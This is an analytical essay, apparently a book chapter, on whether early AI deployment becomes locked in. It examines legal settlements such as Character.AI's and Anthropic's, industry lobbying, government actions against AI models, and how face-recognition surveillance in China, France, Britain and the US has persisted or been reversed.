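Even the most famous example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard, is in doubt. Its inventor arranged the keys in 1873 to stop them jamming. Arthur called the layout plainly inefficient for modern typists and mentioned reports that the Dvorak layout was 35% faster. Liebowitz and Margolis later examined those claims and found much of the evidence unreliable, some of which came from tests involving Dvorak himself. Researchers studying AI could avoid some of these problems by listing the industry's common practices now, before anyone knows which will last, and checking all of them again in five years.

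## Records of settlements, lobbying and corporate power

Courts and legislatures can end a practice that an industry wants to keep, such as copying books from pirate websites, but only if a case reaches a ruling or a bill passes. AI companies can pay to settle cases and can lobby against bills. Court orders, lobbying records and company accounts show some of what the companies have done.

### How a settlement affects later cases

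In a settlement, the defendant usually pays to end a lawsuit without admitting fault. The case then ends without a verdict or an appeals court decision. In the United States, a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, but an appeals court's ruling binds the lower courts in its area.

A company that faces many similar suits can choose which ones to settle. Suppose it faces 31 suits worth $10 million each. In one, the facts look bad and it has a 70% chance of losing. In each of the other 30, its chance of losing is 50%, but a binding ruling in the first suit would raise that to 80% if the company lost and lower it to 20% if it won. Losing the first suit would therefore cost it an average of $90 million more across the others, and winning would save it the same amount. On average, fighting the first suit would cost $7 million in the suit itself and $36 million in the others, so the company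 should be willing to pay up to $43 million to settle a suit worth $10 million.

If the company had only a 30% chance of losing the first suit, it would expect to gain $33 million by fighting and would have no reason to settle. Binding rulings would then come mostly from cases that favor the company. The legal scholar Marc Galanter described this advantage of "repeat players" in 1974. A family or an author usually has only one case, and little reason to turn down a good offer for a ruling that would help strangers.

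A public settlement amount can also set a benchmark for what people with similar claims ask for and what other companies expect to pay.

### The Character.AI settlements

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several suits over harm to young users. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filings contained no settlement terms or admission of liability. The agreements covered Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to CNN's Clare Duffy. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, a Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case.

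The settlement ended the companies' chance to overturn an early ruling in that case. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protects speech whether or not the speaker is human. Judge Anne Conway, who declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech, replied that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Mintz's *AI Law Moratorium Faces Senate Hurdles* (2025). (An LLM is a large language model.)

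A defendant in a federal court cannot automatically appeal such a ruling before the case ends. The judge can allow an immediate appeal on a debatable legal question if the answer might significantly speed up the case, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* by FIRE, a free speech group. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Judge Conway to allow one, arguing that the first cases about a new speech technology have an "outsized and long-lasting impact". Conway refused in July 2025, noting that Garcia's suit would go ahead even if the appeals court disagreed with her, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025). The companies settled six months later.

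The ruling that remains is one the companies opposed, so this is not a simple case of a company paying to avoid unfavorable law. Other plaintiffs can cite the ruling, but it was preliminary and binds nobody else. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) lists questions the settlements leave open, including whether a chatbot is a product and how to prove that it caused a suicide. Calvert thinks the free speech question may matter most. If the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce, most negligence claims would probably fail.

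That question is already before another court, where the widow of a man killed in the Florida State University shooting has argued that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The Character.AI settlements may therefore have only delayed an answer.

The amounts Character.AI and Google paid to settle with families are not public. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented families suing Character.AI, also filed seven suits against OpenAI in November 2025. Its lawyers presumably know the amounts, even if they cannot reveal them, while OpenAI and families with other lawyers have to guess.

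The larger loss from the settlement may be information. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts the two companies with social media firms that were then weeks away from a trial. A trial would have made company documents and employees' testimony public. Other developers could have learned from these, as the case for iterative deployment assumes they will, but they can learn very little from a confidential settlement.

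### Anthropic's settlement with authors

Authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books without permission. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was *fair use*, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court wrote that training would often be illegal because AI-written books could flood the market for the originals. An appeals court could have resolved this disagreement, but Anthropic settled that August for $1.5 billion.

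The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved a settlement covering 482,460 books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. The settlement pays about $3,100 per book before fees and costs, and authors who share the rights with a publisher must share the payment. The notice to authors said that a court could award between $200 and $150,000 per book. The total would have been about $360 million at $750 per book, the ordinary minimum, and about $72 billion at the maximum.

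By April 2026, owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of the books, and only 350 had validly opted out. This shows that most preferred the money to suing alone, which few authors could afford, but not that they were satisfied. *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (Veltman, 2026) reports that some authors consider the payment small compensation for a continuing threat. First payments, about 70% of each award, were due in the week of 23 November, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website.

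In the settlement, authors gave up only their claims about how Anthropic acquired and copied the books before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what its models produce and over anything the company does later. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Some objectors also wanted it to delete models, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín held that this went beyond what the settlement could provide. Anthropic had stated that none of its commercially released models was trained on the two pirate libraries.

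The parties settled when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was about to consider whether the authors could sue as a group, so the court never decided the question. It may still hear an appeal, but only about lawyers' fees, because two firms are contesting their exclusion from them, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out that the deal ended the case without the precedent that other AI companies fear. But Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) notes that copyright owners have brought dozens of such cases, so another one could still produce a binding ruling.

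The settlement pays $3,000 per book for piracy, not for training. A developer could buy the same number of books at $20 each for under $10 million, so the settlement gives companies a very strong reason to buy their copies. Each author would then earn the royalty on one sale, and the training itself would be legal under Alsup's ruling. The price may also favour large companies. Anthropic announced the settlement in the same week as a $13 billion fundraising round, and a small rival facing the same claim might have gone bankrupt.

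### The rejected Google Books settlement

An earlier settlement would have gone much further. Google had scanned more than 12 million library books, millions of them still in copyright, and showed short excerpts in search results. Authors and publishers sued in 2005. Under the settlement, Google would have paid $60 to $300 for each book it had already scanned. Unless the owners told it not to, it could also have sold whole out-of-print books online and shared the revenue with them.

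Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. In *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc* (Chin, 2011), he accepted that the payments for past copying were reasonable. He objected to the part about the future, which would have let Google sell whole books when the lawsuit was only about scanning and excerpts. Copyright owners who did nothing, including many who could not be found, would have licensed Google to use their work. Google would also have gained an advantage over competitors that had asked permission first. Chin thought Congress should decide how to treat unclaimed books.

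| | Google Books | Character.AI and Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $60 to $300 per scanned book, plus a share of later sales | Undisclosed | About $3,000 per book |
| Claims about future conduct | Owners would have given some up | Terms undisclosed | Owners keep them |
| Effect on people covered who did nothing | They would have licensed future use | None; each family agreed separately | They gave up past claims |
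| Result | Judge rejected it in 2011 | Parties settled in 2026 | Judge approved it in 2026 |

If Chin had approved the Google deal, a private contract would have set the rules for millions of books, and undoing it would have become harder as readers and libraries came to rely on it. Anthropic's settlement has no such effect. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) makes this comparison and adds that Anthropic's settlement does not cap later claims. The Guild sued Google and then supported the deal that Chin rejected, but it is right about the Anthropic terms.

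The rest of the Google case complicates the lesson, because it shows that a binding ruling can entrench a practice more firmly than a settlement does. Chin ruled in 2013 that the scanning was fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015. The authors won no damages, and AI companies now cite the decision in their own defence.

### A race against a new interest group

The economic models of deployment treat the chance that adoption can be reversed as given. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025), a political economist at Stanford, explains why that chance might shrink. Callander agrees with Gans that people learn about a technology's harms mainly by using it. Wider use teaches policymakers about the harms, but it also makes the industry richer and more powerful. By the time policymakers know which rules they want, the industry may be able to block them.

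In Callander's account, an industry's political power depends on how many votes it can deliver through its workers and suppliers, how much the public sympathises with it, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where they can affect elections. Power therefore doesn't rise in exact proportion to sales, and a company with huge profits and few employees may have less of it than its profits suggest.

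Callander's argument implies, though Callander doesn't spell it out, that slower AI adoption doesn't necessarily lead to better rules. Suppose policymakers learn enough to write good rules once 30% of businesses use AI, but the industry can block those rules once 20% do. The industry can then block them whether adoption takes two years or twenty, because slower adoption delays policymakers' learning as much as it delays the industry's power. A slower pace helps only if people also learn from research and the passage of time, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, or if the delay gives policymakers time to limit the industry's power.

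Callander's remedies therefore aim to limit the industry's political power. Congress could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry is strong enough to object. It could also prevent any one company from combining the richest parts of the industry with those that have many workers and a popular message. If companies then competed in politics as well as in the market, they might reveal what they know about each other's risks.

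An agency may offer less protection than Callander hopes. He suggests that finance would look different if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s, and he notes that the Senate's rules make it hard to abolish an agency. But in February 2025, two months before the date on his chapter, the bureau's acting head ordered its staff to stop most of their work, though the law that created the bureau was still in force.

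Callander also expects politics to keep the technology itself from changing. The first companies in a market are also the first to have political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Later companies then have a reason to copy those methods, even if a different approach would be better or safer. Arthur's model leaves out this form of lock-in, which has no benefit to users to offset the loss.

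### Political money and state laws

The chapter is a short theoretical argument whose main example is the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. AI companies and their investors have since begun to spend heavily too. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. It favours light national rules over differing state laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more safeguards on AI.

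This fits Callander's prediction that the industry would become an interest group. The industry is divided, as he hoped, but the side that wants fewer rules started with about five times as much money as the other.

Spending is poor evidence of influence. If a group backs 20 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning anyway, about 18 will win, and the group will look powerful even if its money changed nothing. Counts of lobbying tactics have a similar weakness. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit patterns of "corporate capture" in 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three AI summits. The count suggests such tactics are common in the events the lab chose, but it doesn't measure how often they changed a law.

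Attempts to override state laws are a better test, because they have clear outcomes. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove that provision. The industry's allies tried again that December, when President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

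On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also override some state laws, and nobody would need a licence to evaluate models. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

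A company drafting the law that would govern it is close to what Callander describes. But the draft was only a proposal, and it provoked enough opposition that the company changed it. Anthropic had also paid to elect candidates who favour safeguards, so avoiding regulation is probably not its only aim.

Hardly any harm from a companion chatbot or an image generator would meet the draft's threshold of imminent catastrophe, so states would remain the main source of rules for such products if the final wording let them. AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argues that a national law with only basic disclosure rules could be as harmful as no law if it stopped states from going further. The institute campaigns against the power of AI companies, but its concern is well founded. The Senate rules that would make it hard to abolish a good agency would also make it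 hard to strengthen a weak law, whereas any state can now try a stricter rule without waiting for the others.

### Thirty-year leases

Companies can also entrench themselves through long-term commitments. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy, leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

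A long lease gives a company more reason to fight a new rule. Suppose a rule makes a profitable data centre lose $10 million a year. A company with three years left on the lease would lose $30 million before it could leave. With 30 years left, it would lose $300 million unless it found another tenant, so it could justify spending ten times as much on lobbying. Towns that depend on the building for taxes might side with the company, which would give it some of the local votes that Callander considers important.

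But the commitments are mostly to buildings, chips and electricity, not to any particular model or practice, so the spending entrenches large-scale AI much more than it entrenches the faults of early products. A data centre can run a safer chatbot as easily as a dangerous one, and a rule requiring parental controls would hardly affect its value.

The companies are still vulnerable despite the money. The Next Web also reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. If demand is lower than expected, the leases could weaken the companies and leave cheap computing capacity for their competitors.

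### Governments and competitors push back

The strongest evidence against a freeze comes from June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these events.

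The government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days without a new law, so AI companies are not yet too powerful to regulate. The withdrawal could work only because Anthropic hosted the models itself.

It is harder to tell why the models returned. The company may have satisfied the government's concerns, or the harm to customers may have become too great, but the government has not said enough for outsiders to know. An executive order that month also set up a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in Lawfare's view a licensing system now exists in practice. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing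 Framework* (2026).

These powers apply to the most advanced models, so they do little about the harms of weak ones. They could also become entrenched themselves, and secrecy would make it hard to judge whether officials use them well.

State governments have acted on more ordinary harms. Nine states sued OpenAI between June and October, and two more sued Elon Musk's companies over sexualised images in November. They relied largely on powers they already had, so the industry's success in blocking new laws would not have stopped them. These suits may also end in settlements, but a state has more power than a grieving family to insist on product changes and public reporting.

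Competition also limits the companies' power. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report on American businesses, including Airbnb and DoorDash, that have adopted cheap Chinese models. These businesses are evidently not locked in to the largest American providers. Yet the report warns that removing the Chinese models later would take years, which suggests that businesses that escape dependence on one supplier can become dependent on another.

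The report also recommends barring the Chinese models from federal contract work. There may be good security reasons for this, but it would also protect American companies from competitors, as Callander would expect. The recommendation alone can't show whether security concerns or industry pressure led to it.

### Early laws that lasted

Almost all of these records are less than two years old. A rule that lasts two years may only show that Congress is slow, so older technologies provide better evidence about permanence. In 1996, when relatively few Americans were online, Congress passed Section 230, the liability shield that OpenAI has invoked in the Raine case. It still applies 30 years later, and it now covers companies far larger than any it was written to protect.

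Free speech groups also support Section 230, and many small websites depend on it, so even that history doesn't prove that the industry's money kept the law in place. The law has also changed. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018, 22 years after the law passed.

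## Data and histories of state surveillance

Governments use AI as well as regulate it, and a government that gains a new way to watch people may not want to give it up. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the US government, the economist Robert Higgs argued that the government expanded sharply in wars and depressions and shrank afterwards, but stayed larger than it would have been if it had kept growing at its earlier rate. He called this a *ratchet*.

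To test for a ratchet, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the crisis. Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras and adds 50 a year. After a terrorist attack it buys 500 more, later removes some, and has 1,300 five years after the attack. Without the attack it would have had 1,250, so the ratchet accounts for only 50 of the 300 added cameras.

Some state powers have returned to their earlier level, which counts against Higgs. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939, at the start of the Second World War, and abolished them in 1952. It passed a law for new cards in 2006, but the next government repealed the law and, in 2011, shredded the hard drives that held the identity register. The ratchet is therefore at most a tendency, and some conditions may make it stronger.

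### Face recognition and protest in China

One such condition is that surveillance may help the government that buys it stay in power. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AI-tocracy* with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020 and a database of almost 3 million government contracts. They identified 28,023 contracts between security agencies and face recognition companies. One contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people.

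Local security agencies bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events in a quarter, purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter, or about 0.7 contracts, compared with an average of 1.7.

Fast-growing cities might both have more protests and buy more technology, so the researchers repeated the analysis using unrest predicted from the weather. Thunder or heavy rain can affect whether people gather in a city when there are protests elsewhere in China, but police purchases can't affect the weather. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

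They also used the weather to test whether the technology suppressed protest. If favourable weather brings 20 extra protests to a prefecture with an average stock of face recognition, it brings about 15 to one whose stock is a standard deviation higher. The true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, so good local government in general probably doesn't explain the result. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest either, but cameras combined with face recognition cut the effect of the weather by more than half.

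The companies that supplied the police also benefited. In the two years after its first security contract in a restless prefecture, a company released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, half of them for commercial customers. Measured against companies that won other government contracts in similar places, the gain was 4 to 10 products, depending on the statistical controls. Suppliers were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting.

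Together these results describe a loop:

1. After unrest, a local government buys face recognition.
2. The system makes later protests less likely, so the government faces less pressure to change its policies or give up the system.
3. The supplier uses the money, and possibly the police data, to build better products.
4. The government can buy a stronger system after the next unrest.

Each step has some support, but nobody has observed the whole loop running for decades. Beraja and colleagues say they don't attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Still, the loop is a serious problem for learning by doing, which relies on people complaining when a technology harms them, because the buyer here may count fewer complaints as success.

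### Exports to other governments

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Compared with its trade in other advanced technologies, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American exports showed no such pattern.

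Autocracies and weak democracies, but not mature democracies, were also 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import the technology from China in years when unrest was one standard deviation higher. After anti-government protests, one such government, Uganda's, used Huawei's face recognition against dissent and explored connecting it to the tax and immigration agencies, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

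In the study, one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most Chinese surveillance AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. But if six of the 44 countries had become democracies at random, the heavy importers would have had one or none about 11% of the time.

Even a much larger gap would leave the cause uncertain. Governments determined to stay in power may buy surveillance, rig elections and import weapons at the same time, and these countries did buy more Chinese arms in years of unrest. The researchers accept that surveillance imports and declining elections may both result from a move towards tighter control. Their data also leave out secret deals. Cross-country data can show who buys the technology and when, but not whether a particular country would have become a democracy without it.

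### France's Olympic trial

A French law of May 2023 let police and transport companies use software to analyse live camera images at large events until 31 March 2025. The software could alert staff to an abandoned bag or a dangerously dense crowd, but the law did not allow it to recognise faces. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023) upheld this trial with reservations about how to interpret the law. The Paris Olympics prompted the trial, but according to a review by the Sénat, transport operators and local authorities had already been using such software without knowing whether it was legal.

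Some opponents predicted that the trial would not end. The Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023) records the deputy Ugo Bernalicis telling ministers that they would later ask to make it permanent, and would argue that it had hurt nobody and that everyone on the ground said it worked.

The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), was less favourable. It reports that the software led to very few interventions. The software detected intruders and crowd density satisfactorily, had mixed results with guns and abandoned objects, and did very badly with fires and people who had fallen. But the committee found that staff generally had high expectations of the software, and that it needed to be used for long enough to be worthwhile.

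The trial then lapsed. Parliament had tried to extend it in a transport security law, but in April 2025 the constitutional court struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government tried again in a bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. In December 2025 a speaker in an Assemblée nationale committee said there had been too little time before the 2024 Games, and expected that in 2028 parliament would either pass a new law or abandon the practice. According to the Sénat, negotiators from both chambers agreed to the extension and to more ethical support for the staff involved, and the final text of the bill dates from 5 February 2026.

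This history only partly fits the ratchet, since the legal power disappeared for at least ten months and parliament then openly debated its return. It is more worrying that poor results became an argument for testing the software longer, since good results would have been an argument for keeping it. When lawmakers don't decide beforehand which results would end a trial, any result can be used to justify continuing with the software.

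A bill described by the Assemblée nationale would let shops use software similar to that used for the Olympics, under the same safeguards. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent of the extension said that some cities were already using such tools illegally. France's data protection regulator, CNIL (2024), inspected four services of the interior ministry and eight communes after journalists reported that police were using BriefCam, a video analysis program with face recognition.

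*Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) reports that Toulouse tested a controversial program. A person quoted in the article says they are technically ready to find a wanted person on live street cameras if the law ever allows it. The city plans to add 152 cameras in 2027, for a total of 925 (McCulloch, 2026, *Toulouse to boost number of security cameras in city*). French police are also testing AI meant to predict riots (Blanvillain, 2026, *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA*).

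### Clearview AI

The American company Clearview AI copied photographs of faces from social media and other websites without asking the people in them. Its software converts each face into a *template*, a list of numbers it can compare with the templates of other faces. Police can upload a picture of a suspect and see where else the face appears online. The company had about 3 billion images when the New York Times exposed it in January 2020, and it advertised more than 50 billion by 2024.

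The database grew while regulators and courts were acting against it.

| Date | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Italy, Greece and France each fine Clearview €20 million | Orders to delete residents' data; France adds €5.2 million in 2023 for non-compliance |
| May 2022 | Britain fines it £7.5 million | A tribunal cancels the fine in 2023; a higher one sides with the regulator in October 2025 |
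| May 2022 | Clearview settles with the American Civil Liberties Union and others | It stops selling the database to most US businesses, and to Illinois police for five years |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands fines it €30.5 million | Clearview disputes the regulator's authority |
| March 2025 | A US judge approves a class action settlement | People in the database get a claim to 23% of the company's value |

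The EU fines against Clearview total about €96 million, but the company has no office in the EU, and regulators have struggled to enforce their decisions. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Regulators can punish local customers more easily than they can make an American company delete its images of Europeans' faces. Sweden's regulator, for example, fined the national police in 2021 for using Clearview.

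The class action settlement gives the victims a stake in Clearview, which was worth about $52 million at the valuation used in court. The stake will be worth more if Clearview sells more searches of their faces, so the victims have a financial incentive to favor those sales.

Clearview still has government customers. 404 Media reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $3.75 million contract with the company in September 2025, and Wired reported a smaller contract with the border agency in February 2026. Deleting Clearview's database would be technically far easier than removing someone's data from a language model, because each face template is a separate record. Clearview keeps the database mainly because customers still pay for the service and no authority has forced the company to stop.

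### Live face recognition in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police began testing live face recognition in 2016 and started regular use in 2020. Cameras, often on a van, compare passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used the technology unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to put on the list. The force rewrote its policies and later resumed using it.

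In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten new live facial recognition vans for seven police forces. The announcement's title, as cited in *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), gives their purpose as "to catch high-harm offenders". That December the Home Office began a public consultation on a dedicated legal framework for the technology, which had never had one. In January 2026, before the consultation closed, it announced an increase to 50 vans.

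The Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from facial recognition in the year to September 2025. Its cameras scanned over 3 million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts, of which ten were false. That is a low error rate, about one alert in 200. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, but ten cases are too few to measure bias well. The number of arrests doesn't show how many of the people arrested would have been caught anyway.

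The police say they immediately delete the face data of anyone who doesn't match the watchlist. If so, this system doesn't build up a database of passers-by as Clearview does. But the police still accumulate vans and trained officers, and the public grows used to being scanned.

### Bans in American cities and the EU

In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own agencies from using face recognition. Reuters reported that about two dozen US state and local governments had restricted the technology by the end of 2021. Some of these restrictions lasted longer than others.

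| Place | Restriction | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban on use by city agencies, 2019 | Ban stayed, but police asked other agencies to run searches, the Washington Post reported in 2024 |
| California | Ban on face recognition in police body cameras, 2020 | Expired at the start of 2023 |
| Portland, Oregon | Ban covering city agencies and many private businesses, 2020 | Ban stayed |
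| New Orleans | Ban on police use, 2020 | Council allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes in 2022 |
| Virginia | Near-ban on use by local police, 2021 | Legislature replaced it with rules allowing use in 2022 |

Two of the five bans lasted, but these are well-known cases, so 40% isn't a reliable survival rate, and no official register of such bans exists from which to calculate one. A ban can also stay in force without covering every use. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes a Portland developer who was building a tool to identify police officers and learned that the ban did not apply to the project because it was a private use.

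More recently, campaigners have had success against cameras that read number plates. Vogel (2026), in *La lutte contre les caméras de surveillance est un combat*, counts more than 80 American localities that rejected the cameras, cancelled them or switched them off. Rejections don't reverse an existing practice, so the number of reversals is smaller. The main supplier, Flock Safety, has said it serves more than 5,000 communities, so even 80 cancellations would be under 2% of them. But the cancellations show that a town can get rid of surveillance equipment it has already installed.

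The EU's AI Act goes further than most American laws. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build face recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is essentially Clearview's method. It also bans police from using AI to identify people in public in real time, except to find victims of certain crimes, prevent imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. To use an exception, police need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or independent authority.

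The exceptions could make it easier for police to expand their use of the technology later. A city that buys a system to look for kidnapped children also has the equipment to look for protesters, and only the law then limits how it is used. The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded video, which the Act treats as high-risk but allows, or software like France's that detects events without identifying anyone.

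### Facebook's deleted templates

In one of the largest reversals, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced in November 2021 that it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. Facebook had used the system since 2010 to suggest whom users should tag in photographs. Meta cited public concern and uncertain regulation for the decision, and had already agreed to pay $650 million to settle a privacy suit in Illinois.

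Deleting the templates stopped Facebook from recognising those people automatically, but users' photographs stayed on the site, and Meta kept the software that had made the templates. The deletion therefore protected people only as long as Meta chose not to make new templates.

Meta began using face recognition again in October 2024, in tests to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' pictures and to help people recover locked accounts. It said it would delete the face data immediately after each comparison. This use is much narrower than the old system, and it protects some of the people it scans. But in February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its smart glasses, so that wearers could identify people they met. That would affect people who had never agreed to Meta's terms. Meta had already agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over the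 old tagging system, so even very large settlements had not made it give up the technology permanently.

### Which parts persist

People often talk about surveillance as one thing that either stays or goes, but its parts can last for different lengths of time.

| Part | Example of persistence | Example of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Clearview's grew despite fines | Meta deleted its templates; Britain destroyed its identity register |
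| Cameras | Toulouse is adding 152 | Some American towns switched off plate readers |
| Legal powers | France renewed its trial | The same trial had lapsed for at least ten months |
| Trained staff | Chinese police who bought AI hired a larger share of desk officers | No clear example among these cases |

One real reversal is enough to disprove the claim that surveillance never recedes, but these examples don't show how often it recedes, because famous cases are a poor sample here, as they are of industry practices. For example, a police force that lets a software licence expire may leave no public record. The lack of an example for staff may also reflect what people choose to report.

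Reversing one part of a surveillance system does less if the other parts remain. Noovo Info's *Hong Kong active la reconnaissance faciale par IA sur son réseau de vidéosurveillance* (2026) reports that Hong Kong's authorities have installed more than 5,000 cameras since 2024 and switched on AI face recognition across the network in November 2026. A future government could switch off the face recognition, but if the cameras stayed up, its successor could turn it back on without rebuilding the network.

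## Whether irreversible harm defeats iterative deployment

Some harm remains after a government switches off face recognition or a company withdraws a chatbot. Whether this defeats the argument for releasing weak AI systems early depends on what that argument requires.

### What the argument needs to be true

OpenAI's argument can hold even if early errors are irreversible, as long as society survives them and learns enough to make the next system safer. Deaths in plane crashes are irreversible, but investigating the crashes helped make flying much safer.

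The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended this way of learning after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he wrote that "without error there is no learning". He accepted that first models are rarely reliable and that pioneers suffer for this.

Some writers think iterative deployment requires more than surviving its failures. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, notes that calling a technology an experiment suggests that people can stop it, adjust it or withdraw from it. People can learn without that control. Stability AI, for example, couldn't recall its first image model but filtered the training data for its second. But when nobody can stop the cause of a harm, there is no upper limit on how much harm it does.

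The individual steps of OpenAI's argument hold up unevenly:

- **Limited abilities do limited damage.** This is only partly true, because damage also depends on how many people use a system and how much authority institutions give it.
- **Society survives and can still correct its course.** Society has survived every harm described so far. Whether its ability to correct itself is intact is harder to judge.
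- **Developers see failures and repair them.** Uber did after the Tempe crash. But a second Tesla driver died under a trailer after investigators had published the lesson of the first death. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on disasters in aviation, nuclear power and finance, and argues that important lessons from them remain unlearned because safety depends on organisations and incentives as well as technology.
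- **The next system benefits from the repairs.** This requires it to resemble the current one.

The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it rests on comparing release in steps with building in private and releasing everything at once. A developer could instead release in smaller steps, to fewer people. The argument supports releasing in steps but doesn't establish how large they should be.

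### Harm to people who never agreed

The woman who died in Tempe wasn't an Uber customer, and the women in sexual deepfakes didn't choose to use an image generator. Doctors need a patient's consent before trying an experimental drug, so it seems wrong that a company can test its software on strangers.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because some of its effects will surprise people however carefully they try to predict them. But he doubts that individual consent can work. Nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect, and even if they could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. The information about risks that people would need in order to consent also doesn't exist yet.

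Two engineering ethicists, Martin and Schinzinger, suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people who face similar risks. Van de Poel replies that requiring unanimity may be too strict, since it gives every member a veto, and he doubts that a majority vote would still be informed consent. He prefers to start from four broader principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice.

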